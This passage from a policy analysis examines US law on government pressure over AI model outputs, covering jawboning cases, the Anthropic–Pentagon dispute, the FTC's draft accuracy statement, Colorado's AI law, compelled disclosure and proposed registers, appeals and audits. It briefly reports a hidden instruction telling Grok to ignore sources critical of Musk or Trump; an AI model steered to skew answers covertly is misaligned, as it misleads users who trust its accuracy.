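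A court would probably treat Blackburn's demand as persuasion. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Amazon that it was promoting a book with false claims about COVID-19. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), an appeals court found that her letter was probably not coercive, partly because a single senator can't punish a company. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from suits over what they say in a hearing. Google's quick response suggests that the demand worked, but it doesn't suggest that Google feared punishment. Still, Blackburn could have asked Google to block the false stories, which would have been easier to justify than demanding that it shut down the whole model.

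Officials can also publish their evidence and let people judge it. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots' voting advice was unreliable and tilted towards parties on the far left and far right. A warning that helps voters decide whether to trust a chatbot is closer to persuasion than to coercion, even if the agency can fine the same companies for other reasons. Mchangama, however, lists this one among governments' attempts to shape what people can learn from AI.

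### Why pressure is harder to prove with a model

The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could point to specific restrictions on their posts and accounts, and the case record ran to more than 26,000 pages, but they still couldn't prove enough to establish standing. A chatbot user bringing a similar claim would have even less evidence.

Suppose an official privately asks a developer to have its model call the laboratory theory false, and a new version does so three months later. No post disappears, and nobody receives a notice. The developer will have changed many other things in the meantime, any of which might explain the new answer, and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different days. The developer can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it had its own reasons to fight misinformation.

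The user would be suing as a listener, and Barrett's opinion made such suits difficult. A judge could treat this case differently, because someone who asked ChatGPT a question and got a distorted answer has a closer connection to the speech than someone who might have read a stranger's post. But winning might not change the answer, because even if a judge orders an official to stop pressuring the developer, the model's judgment about what is false remains in its weights, and the developer is free to leave it there.

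Changes to a system prompt are easier to trace if the developer publishes each version with its date. Researchers can also establish when an answer changed by asking the model the same questions every day. To show why it changed, they would still need messages between government officials and the developer.

The developer has those messages and the clearest right to sue, but it may prefer to comply quietly if it needs the government's goodwill.

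### Contracts and control over releases

AI developers depend on the federal government in some ways that social media companies don't. The government buys their models, controls their export and can now delay their release.

A government may choose its suppliers and refuse terms it dislikes, but it may not end a contract to punish a supplier's speech. The Supreme Court established this in 1996 in the case of Keen Umbehr, a Kansas rubbish hauler who had criticised his county's commissioners.

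In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Comments* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes Trump calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out.

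The government has a serious argument that a supplier shouldn't decide how an army uses what it buys, and it could have acted on that argument by ending the contract. The label and the threat went further because they could hurt Anthropic's business with other customers. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked the measures after finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The next month an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law, but neither ruling was final.

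Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to a Federal Trade Commission proposal on AI accuracy, which they fear would give officials another way to apply pressure. They contrast Anthropic's treatment with that of xAI, which won a military contract worth up to $200 million shortly after Grok praised Hitler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts with the same maximum value that summer, which weakens the contrast.

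Anthropic's dispute was about how the military could use a model, not what the model told people. But a developer that watched it might hesitate to refuse an official's request about its own model's answers.

Control over releases could be even more effective, because a developer delayed by a few weeks may lose its lead. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*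 (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Governments have good reasons to examine a model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. There is no public evidence that officials have used these reviews to change what a model says about a disputed claim. But if an official who can delay a release merely remarks that the model is unfair to the president, the developer may suspect an offer like the one Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether this had happened. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

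The Supreme Court dealt with a similar danger in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board before showing them. The justices ruled that a state could do this only if its censors decided quickly and, when they banned a film, promptly went to court to justify the ban. Congress could set similar deadlines for reviews of AI models, limit them to security and require a judge's approval for a long delay.

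### Public logs and a right to sue

The *JAWBONE Act*, which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would make it illegal for federal officials to coerce an AI company into adding, changing or removing lawful output. The sponsors say in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that current law often fails because private messages are hard to uncover and courts dismiss cases when officials leave office. The bill's supporters include groups that seldom agree on other issues, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and Americans for Tax Reform.

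The bill would let people harmed by coercion sue for damages, which would avoid one of the main problems in *Murthy*. Barrett wrote that past injuries would have been "the whole ball game" if the plaintiffs had wanted compensation instead of an order about the future. A judge could also allow 30 days of limited evidence-gathering, and extend it once by up to 30 more, before deciding whether to dismiss a case. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) adds that a suit could go ahead even if the pressure had failed. A developer could easily use that provision, but a chatbot user would still need to show a real injury, because the Constitution requires one and Congress can't waive that requirement.

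The bill would also create a log of officials' contacts with AI companies about the output of the companies' systems or the policies behind it. Agencies would have to report these contacts, including phone calls and written messages, at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise each contact and list every request for a change, while a few members of Congress could see the full record. Companies could file complaints through the same website, and each agency's inspector general would check its reporting at least every two years.

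The log would leave out classified information, which could include much of a security review, and contacts connected with lawful investigations. It would also rely partly on officials to report themselves. The bill covers only federal officials, so it wouldn't have applied to Bailey, and courts might not read it to cover a senator such as Blackburn. FIRE has proposed its own disclosure law, the SMART Act, and suggests that states adopt similar reforms, which could cover state attorneys general.

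Some officials may stop sharing useful information if they have to log every contact. Facebook asked the CDC for reliable information early in the pandemic, and the FBI warned companies about foreign influence campaigns. The U.S. Senate bill is meant to limit this risk by having courts consider whether an official supplied useful facts or made clear, as CISA usually did, that a message had no legal force.

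A log would record what officials asked for but not how developers responded, so it would be more useful if developers also published dated notes of changes to their models' rules. If the log showed that an official complained about the laboratory theory in March, and OpenAI's notes showed that it changed its guidance on the theory in April, a plaintiff would have the kind of evidence that Hines lacked.

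## May a government require AI models to be accurate or neutral?

An American agency can require the models it buys for its own staff to be accurate and neutral. The government can also punish a company that lies to customers about its product. But the First Amendment probably prevents it from ordering every developer to meet an official standard of accuracy or neutrality, because officials would have to decide which answers to disputed questions are right. The Trump administration has already set terms for the models it buys, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has proposed to go further as a regulator.

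### The government as a buyer

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that a developer may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

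The first principle gives a sensible result for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, since a model would have to state that the evidence is incomplete. The second is less even-handed than it sounds. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the concepts it names: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The list has no conservative counterpart. Some of these concepts include factual claims that researchers debate. Psychologists, for example, disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behavior, so a developer that trained its model to treat the whole idea as dogma would be making a contested truth judgment.

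Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Nazi period. Google said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where that was plainly wrong. Users hadn't asked for this variety, and it made the pictures less accurate.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, but the guidance discourages them from demanding a model's weights. The guidance therefore relies more on paperwork than on federal testing of a model's answers.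 The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, complains in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that agencies still can't inspect the training data or the systems that retrieve sources.

A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator because it is deciding how to do its own work. A department that wants a plain-spoken chatbot for its staff can decline to buy one that moralizes, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse the contract and keep selling to everyone else. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's plan, accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys.

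That freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that American groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agency could specify how its own copy of a model answers questions about race, but not how the developer's public chatbot answers them. The two versions are hard to separate in practice, because it may be cheaper for a developer to train one model for all its customers. A contract term could then change the answers given to people who have never dealt with the government.

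### The FTC's theory of deception

In Executive Order 14319, Trump also wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how AI models work when they are sold to private customers. Five months later, in Executive Order 14365, he told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft of its explanation, which it released on 1 July 2026. Trump had removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025.

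The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1984 the FTC has treated a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it could affect their decisions.

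The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly and implicitly, that their models aim to give the best answers they can. Its examples include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC says people believe these promises, so a company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to pursue another aim.

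To show that people trust AI, the FTC cites a finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The number comes from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The Rutgers researchers also found that users rarely ask for evidence. But people may not check an answer because the question doesn't matter much, or because they doubt the answer and ignore it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites several surveys in which Americans said they distrust AI. The FTC has no survey of what people think developers are trying to achieve, which is the point that matters most to its theory.

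The FTC uses "steering" to mean a deliberate design choice that directs a model towards an aim users didn't request and wouldn't expect. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices". The motive can be the developer's own politics, public pressure or a state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations, meaning errors caused by the limits of the technology, don't count as steering, but that a company could still break the law by lying about how often they happen.

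A company can avoid liability by telling people what its model prioritises. The notice must be clear enough to change what they expect, and more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from those expectations. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be.

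Applied to a developer that advertises accuracy, the theory would probably work like this:

| What the developer does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Its model invents a scientific paper about the virus | No deception, because the cause is a technical limit |
| It trains the model to deny the laboratory theory because staff sincerely think the theory is false | No deception, because the aim is accuracy |
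| It trains the model to deny the theory to please a health agency, and tells nobody | Deception |
| It does the same, with a notice in the terms of service | Deception |
| It does the same, with a clear notice beside the answers | No deception |

The second and third models could give identical answers, so an investigator would need the developer's internal messages to tell them apart. The theory also doesn't cover a company whose executives decide in private that a disputed claim is false and honestly believe it. That company has kept its promise to aim for accuracy, though its users may still ask what gave it the right to decide.

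The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to use its existing powers. To penalise a developer, the FTC would still have to win a case under Section 5.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act originally required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended unequal effects, in important decisions about people. In Executive Order 14365, Trump warned that this requirement could force models to produce false results. xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that Colorado was compelling developers to discriminate. PPC Land reports that on 27 April a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to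 enforce the law, or any amendment to it, until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge.

The legislature then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates to 14 May. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, it covers software that materially influences decisions in fields such as jobs, schooling, housing, loans, insurance and health care, and excludes systems not intended for those uses. Developers must give their customers documentation, and the customers must notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination that was already illegal in Colorado, the law divides the fault between the developer and its customer. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended,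 advertised or otherwise supported. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the law very differently, objecting to a "disparate impact" standard that would force companies to retrain their models or withhold lawful answers. This description fits the 2024 version of the law better. Sequeira (2026) also reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute.

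The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says that many of the same concerns remain. It has a point about incentives, because a developer that may share the blame for a customer's biased hiring has a reason to adjust the scores its software gives applicants. But neither version of the law requires a general-purpose chatbot to change what it tells the public about a virus or an election, so Colorado is a weak example of a state dictating what AI models treat as true on contested questions.

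The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is also doubtful. A federal law can displace a state law if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Under the FTC's theory, a company could obey both laws by adjusting its hiring scores to comply with Colorado's and clearly telling its customers that it had done so. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could instead argue obstruction, on the grounds that state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has ruled on either argument.

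The FTC can't settle the matter by announcing its view. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission ordered Comcast to stop interfering with some internet traffic, relying on principles from a policy statement. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements don't give an agency new powers. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws and declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on such laws.

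### The case for the FTC's statement

No company should be able to sell a chatbot as truth-seeking while secretly giving it a different purpose. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, and the FTC could argue that it is punishing the company for breaking a promise rather than for expressing an opinion. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 of the FTC Act and lists several recent cases in which the FTC enforced it against AI companies.

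In some cases the FTC could prove deception without deciding what is true. xAI blamed an employee for instructing Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. If managers had ordered it, the FTC could have shown that xAI promised customers an unfiltered search for truth and hid a filter from them, without having to establish who spreads the most misinformation.

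FDD wants the FTC to go further. Its researchers found that American models draw too heavily on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts, partly because those outlets publish a lot and are free to read. FDD wants chatbots to tell people when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. It argues that this wouldn't require anyone to judge whether the information is true, which is an advantage. But someone would still have to decide which governments are hostile. FDD lists Turkey and Qatar, two American allies, alongside China, Iran and Russia as countries that try to influence models.

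### Why groups on the left and right object

Critics reply that a promise to seek truth is too vague to test. In one of the FTC's earlier cases, the company Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Testing could show that Workado's claim was false without settling a political argument, but no similar test shows whether Claude is "helpful" or Grok is "truth-seeking". The Cato Institute compares these phrases to the *New York Times* motto "All the News That's Fit to Print" and Fox News's old slogan, "Fair & Balanced". Many Americans think one or the other is untrue, but few would want a federal agency to decide whether it is.

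Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the same comparison and also object to the remedy. A company that makes a false claim can normally fix the problem by withdrawing it. Under the proposal, they argue, a company that once called its model accurate would have to build it to the FTC's idea of accuracy or publish a disclaimer. The FTC could answer that a company may change its marketing instead, but it also finds a promise of accuracy in the basic purpose of AI products, which a company cannot withdraw.

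The FTC would also struggle to measure ideological distortion. Published tests of political slant disagree, sometimes about the same company's models, and the FTC concedes that the line "may be difficult to draw". Its examples include models that correct historical injustices or promote "so-called 'equity'", but none that flatter a president or play down climate change. A developer could reasonably conclude that an answer that annoys conservatives is riskier than one that annoys liberals.

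Cato and the three civil liberties groups warn that a later administration could enforce the statement in the opposite political direction. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine a future commission that finds a model's discussion of climate science or vaccines deceptive, and Cato imagines one that penalises a model for emphasising biological sex. This concern matters even to people who support the statement because they trust the present FTC, since they may not trust the next one.

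Cato also worries about safety measures. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, the company released it again with filters that send some questions to weaker models. Cato thinks these filters could count as steering because users want the best answer. The FTC says that people wouldn't expect a model to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. But much technical information about pathogens, for example, is lawful to publish, so that exception wouldn't cover every reasonable filter. A prominent notice about the filters would probably cover the rest.

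The objectors disagree much more about state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that companies can't build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state could set the rules for the whole country. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that more than 80% of state AI bills fail and that most deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes.

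| Group | FTC as judge of accuracy | State AI laws | What it wants instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF | Opposed | Vary in quality, but don't conflict with Section 5 | Disclosure of plain facts about models |
| EPIC | Opposed | Necessary while Congress does nothing | Leave any override to Congress |
| Cato Institute | Opposed | Often violate free speech | Teach people to evaluate AI answers |
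| R Street Institute | Opposed | A harmful patchwork | A national framework from Congress |

### The civil rights objection

Civil rights groups also want the FTC to withdraw the statement, but mainly to protect people whose applications landlords, lenders and employers judge with AI, rather than chatbot users. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, writing with eight other organisations, says the FTC has ignored extensive evidence that such systems discriminate. It points out that the FTC doesn't cite a single consumer whom a company deceived by obeying a state AI law. Companies that fear a federal case might nevertheless stop checking their software for bias.

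The American Civil Liberties Union's comment to the FTC (ACLU, 2026) separates what a model says from what people use it to do. The First Amendment protects a developer's choice about how its chatbot discusses racism, because that choice is expression. Rejecting a job applicant because of race is conduct, which a state can ban even if software makes the decision. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1973 when it let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. Under this distinction, Colorado may regulate hiring software, but neither Colorado nor the FTC may dictate what ChatGPT says about history.

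These groups also reject the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended jobs to men more often because they searched for work more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that makes the recommendations both fairer and more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise disputes the FTC's claim that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The groups are right that fairness and accuracy are often compatible, but they aren't always. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a lender that insists on approving equal shares of both will make some worse predictions. Whether to accept that loss of accuracy is a question of values, and the FTC's theory would at most require the lender's software supplier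 to be open about it.

### What a government can make a developer disclose

If the government can't set a standard of accuracy, it might still be able to require developers to tell users how their models work. American law on compelled disclosure starts with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under the ruling, a government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome.

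*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows where that permission ends. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against California, even though the notice was accurate, because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject.

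The disclosure the FTC wants looks more like California's notice than Ohio's. A developer might have to announce that its model puts an ideological aim ahead of accuracy, even if the developer believes the model is accurate and the FTC is wrong. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare this to making someone swear to a belief. They cite a 2015 appeals court ruling against a federal requirement that companies say whether their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court objected to making a company publicly condemn itself.

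A law requiring developers to publish their system prompts would make them disclose text they have already written. xAI, for example, would have to reveal Grok's instruction to distrust the media but would not have to call it biased, and readers could judge for themselves. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF therefore think such a law might survive a First Amendment challenge, even if the prompt itself is protected speech. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Executive Order 14319 lets vendors meet its disclosure requirement partly by revealing their prompts.

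A law requiring developers to disclose their system prompts could fail if legislators drafted it badly. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The ACLU cites the case as a warning against forcing companies to give their views on "politically fraught topics". A law that required developers to disclose only their instructions about vaccines, race and elections might fail for the same reason, while one that covered every system prompt would be easier to defend. Developers would also ask to withhold passages that help people get around security measures.

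Publishing prompts would reveal only some contested truth judgments. If a developer has immunized its model against the laboratory theory, the prompt may not mention the theory. Users would learn more from the developer's list of designated falsehoods, which, like the prompt, already exists. Courts might find it harder to call that list uncontroversial, since its purpose is to record which claims the developer rejects.

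### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a broader rule in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), under which companies that provide language models would have a general duty of truthfulness. They found that European law contains only limited duties of this kind, for particular sectors. Their concern was "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but they fear that millions of them will gradually degrade what a society knows.

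Wachter and colleagues propose a duty that would hold a company responsible for careless errors whatever its aims, whereas the FTC's theory excuses honest errors and targets hidden aims. Their proposal doesn't single out one side's ideas, so it avoids the complaint of viewpoint discrimination. They also want companies to align models with the truth through open, democratic processes, which would make it harder for a minister or an executive to impose an answer alone.

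A court or regulator would still have to decide whether a company had broken the duty, which is hard when the claim is disputed. In March 2021, a team convened by the World Health Organization reported that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was "extremely unlikely". A regulator that relied on the report could have accused a developer of carelessness for letting its model call the question open, although many scientists and governments were calling it open within months.

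The legal obstacles are smaller in Europe, where human rights law allows proportionate limits on speech to protect health or reputation. American courts have been much more reluctant to allow such limits. In the 1980s, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A judge could distinguish a publisher that printed someone else's book from a company that built the model giving the advice. But a general duty of truth would still have to overcome *Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

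A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Wachter and colleagues discuss a German case in which Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Google didn't have to review every suggestion in advance but had to act once it was told about an unlawful one. A legislature could similarly require developers to fix proven errors after a complaint and to take reasonable steps to stop their models from inventing sources or misquoting real ones. A judge can check whether a cited study exists and whether a model described it correctly without having to settle disputed questions such as where the virus came from.

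## Which accountability mechanisms could govern these decisions?

American law leaves developers largely free to decide what their models treat as false, so most accountability mechanisms would be voluntary. Social media companies and AI developers have tried several, with mixed results. None passes all six tests of legitimacy on its own.

### Publishing specifications and system prompts

Developers can easily publish documents that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their models to follow, Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI publishes Grok's. Outsiders can then see what changes in them. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) found in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that on 12 July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new instruction allowing politically incorrect answers, three days after deleting a similar one.

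They also surveyed 109 people about system prompts. While 89% wanted some disclosure, only 27% wanted the full text and 23% preferred a summary. Many accepted that openness has risks, with 73% considering security a valid concern and 40% political misuse. The participants were keen AI users (44% used it at least daily), so the wider public may care less.

Reading a prompt doesn't show how the model will behave. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what prompt instructions can achieve. It warns that governing a model through its prompt could give policymakers a "false sense of control". That is a good reason to test models as well, but a prompt still shows what the developer was trying to do. Someone can fairly object to an instruction to distrust the media even if the model ignores it.

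Specifications and prompts only partly meet the test of published rules, because they mostly contain general rules and name few disputed claims. *AI's Political Architecture* recommends that developers also use model cards to document when a model stays neutral, when it states a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Users would learn more about the method but still couldn't find out whether the developer had listed the laboratory theory as false.

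### A public register of designated falsehoods

A register would fill that gap. For each disputed claim on which the developer has told or trained its model to take a position, it would list the exact wording, the verdict (which could be "unresolved"), the evidence, the reasons, the name of any outside body that asked for the entry, and the date of the next review.

Meta's public list of COVID-19 claims is the closest precedent. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Rosen (2020) announced additions to it in February 2021. They included "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" and claims that vaccines are toxic or cause autism, all of which Meta called debunked. When Meta dropped the man-made claim in May, its one-sentence explanation mentioned continuing investigations and advice from health experts. The public could see what was on the list but not the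 evidence for each entry.

Meta's list of COVID-19 misinformation claims eventually grew to about 80. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* found that Meta had consulted more than 180 experts while developing its policy, but had never gone back to the health authorities to ask whether the claims still belonged on the list. The board recommended that Meta review the claims regularly, publish the results, explain why it considered each claim false and keep a record of changes. An AI developer could adopt these recommendations almost unchanged.

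A public register might help people reword a listed claim until the model accepts it, but fact-checkers already publish most such claims, and the developer can keep its training examples and filters private. Lobbying is a more serious risk. Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* describes Democratic lawmakers pressing social media companies to remove more misinformation while Republicans accused them of stifling debate about the laboratory theory. Politicians would lobby over a register too, but they already lobby in private, and naming whoever requested each entry would expose some of this lobbying.

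The cost is manageable if the register covers only disputed claims. Suppose it has 500 entries, each reviewed four times a year, and each review takes a specialist one day. That comes to 2,000 working days a year, or about nine full-time staff. A large developer could easily afford this, though a small one might need to share a register with others. A mistake in a shared register, however, would affect every model that relies on it.

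A register can include only the judgments a developer knows it has made. If training on raters' preferences has led a model to dismiss a theory without the developer's knowledge, the register will omit that judgment.

### Notice and appeal

Few users would consult a register, so the developer could put a mark beside any answer that relies on an entry, with a link to the reasons. The Oversight Board recommends a broader notice for AI models, which would tell users when a law, a company policy, a government request or informal pressure has blocked or influenced an answer. Flagging an answer is easy when software looks up an entry while composing it, but much harder when the judgment is in the model's weights, because the developer may not know which answers the judgment affects.

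Meta's experience shows that appeals can correct many mistakes. Between March 2020 and July 2022, it removed 27 million pieces of content as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, after appeals. But those appeals concerned particular posts. Showing that Meta had mistaken a joke about magnetic vaccines for a serious claim wouldn't take the claim off Meta's list of prohibited claims. A chatbot's users would need to be able to challenge the judgment that a claim is false.

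The person who wrote an entry shouldn't decide appeals against it. The Oversight Board recommended the same separation for appeals against fact-checkers' labels at Meta. The reviewer would also have to publish an answer, because a feedback button that produces no reply fails the contestability test.

Few people may appeal, since users rarely even ask a chatbot for evidence, but one virologist or patients' group with good evidence can be enough to correct an entry for everyone. A large number of appeals would also be manageable. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users appealed, OpenAI would receive 12,000 appeals a week, but thousands might concern the same entry and need only one decision. Reviewers should judge appeals by their evidence rather than their number, so that an organised campaign can't succeed just by submitting more of them.

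### The laboratory theory on three dates

Suppose that a developer had kept a register since the start of the pandemic and that its model consulted the entry whenever someone asked about the origin of the virus. Early in 2020 its staff list "COVID-19 came from a laboratory" as false, citing the statement by 27 scientists in *The Lancet*. Reviewers who didn't write the entry then hear three appeals:

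| Date | Appeal | Decision | The model's answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | A scientist argues that genetic studies can't rule out the escape of a natural virus, and that the statement's organiser led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory | Change "false" to "unresolved"; list the claim that scientists engineered the virus separately, as unsupported | "Nobody has established where the virus came from. Most virologists who have commented favour a natural origin, but there is little direct evidence either way." |
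| June 2021 | A user argues that the entry makes the laboratory theory sound too unlikely, citing the letter from 18 scientists in *Science* | Keep "unresolved"; add the letter and the contrary view of the team convened by the World Health Organization | "This is still unknown. A team convened by the WHO called a laboratory origin extremely unlikely in March, but 18 scientists wrote in May that it remains viable. US intelligence agencies are investigating." |
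| February 2025 | A user asks the reviewers to mark the theory true because the CIA now favours it | Refuse, because the CIA has low confidence and other agencies disagree; add the CIA's view | "This is still disputed. The FBI leans towards a laboratory with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA do so with low confidence. Other US agencies lean towards an animal origin." |

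The 2020 decision benefits from hindsight. Few prominent virologists took the laboratory theory seriously that spring, and reviewers who consulted them could easily have rejected the appeal. The model would then have called the theory false for up to another year. Even so, users could have seen that the entry relied heavily on one statement, and critics would have known what evidence they needed to challenge.

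Fixed review dates alone wouldn't have been enough. Facebook kept the man-made claim on its list for 107 days in 2021. A 90-day review would have fallen on 9 May, a few days before *Science* published the letter, and might have changed nothing. People therefore need to be able to appeal whenever new evidence appears.

The answers could change quickly here because the model looked up the judgment in a register. A model immunized against the theory might have kept treating it as false long after the reviewers' decision in June 2020.

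### Independent audits

An auditor can look for judgments that the register leaves out. Testing a model from outside is fairly cheap and doesn't require the developer's consent, but it can't establish why a model behaves as it does, as the Oversight Board found with political criticism. For that, an auditor needs the training data, earlier versions of the model and the staff's internal messages.

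Even an outside test can put a useful upper limit on how many unlisted claims a model denies. Suppose an auditor picks 300 claims at random from a large collection of disputed claims that aren't in the register, and the model flatly denies none of them. If the model denied 1% of the whole collection, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. The test should also include claims similar to those in the register, because a model trained to deny that scientists engineered the virus may also deny that a natural virus escaped from a lab.

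Standard benchmarks are less helpful. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite reviews that found many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. The three groups suggest that, for now, developers use benchmarks to support claims they have already chosen to make, and that governments wait before requiring benchmarks.

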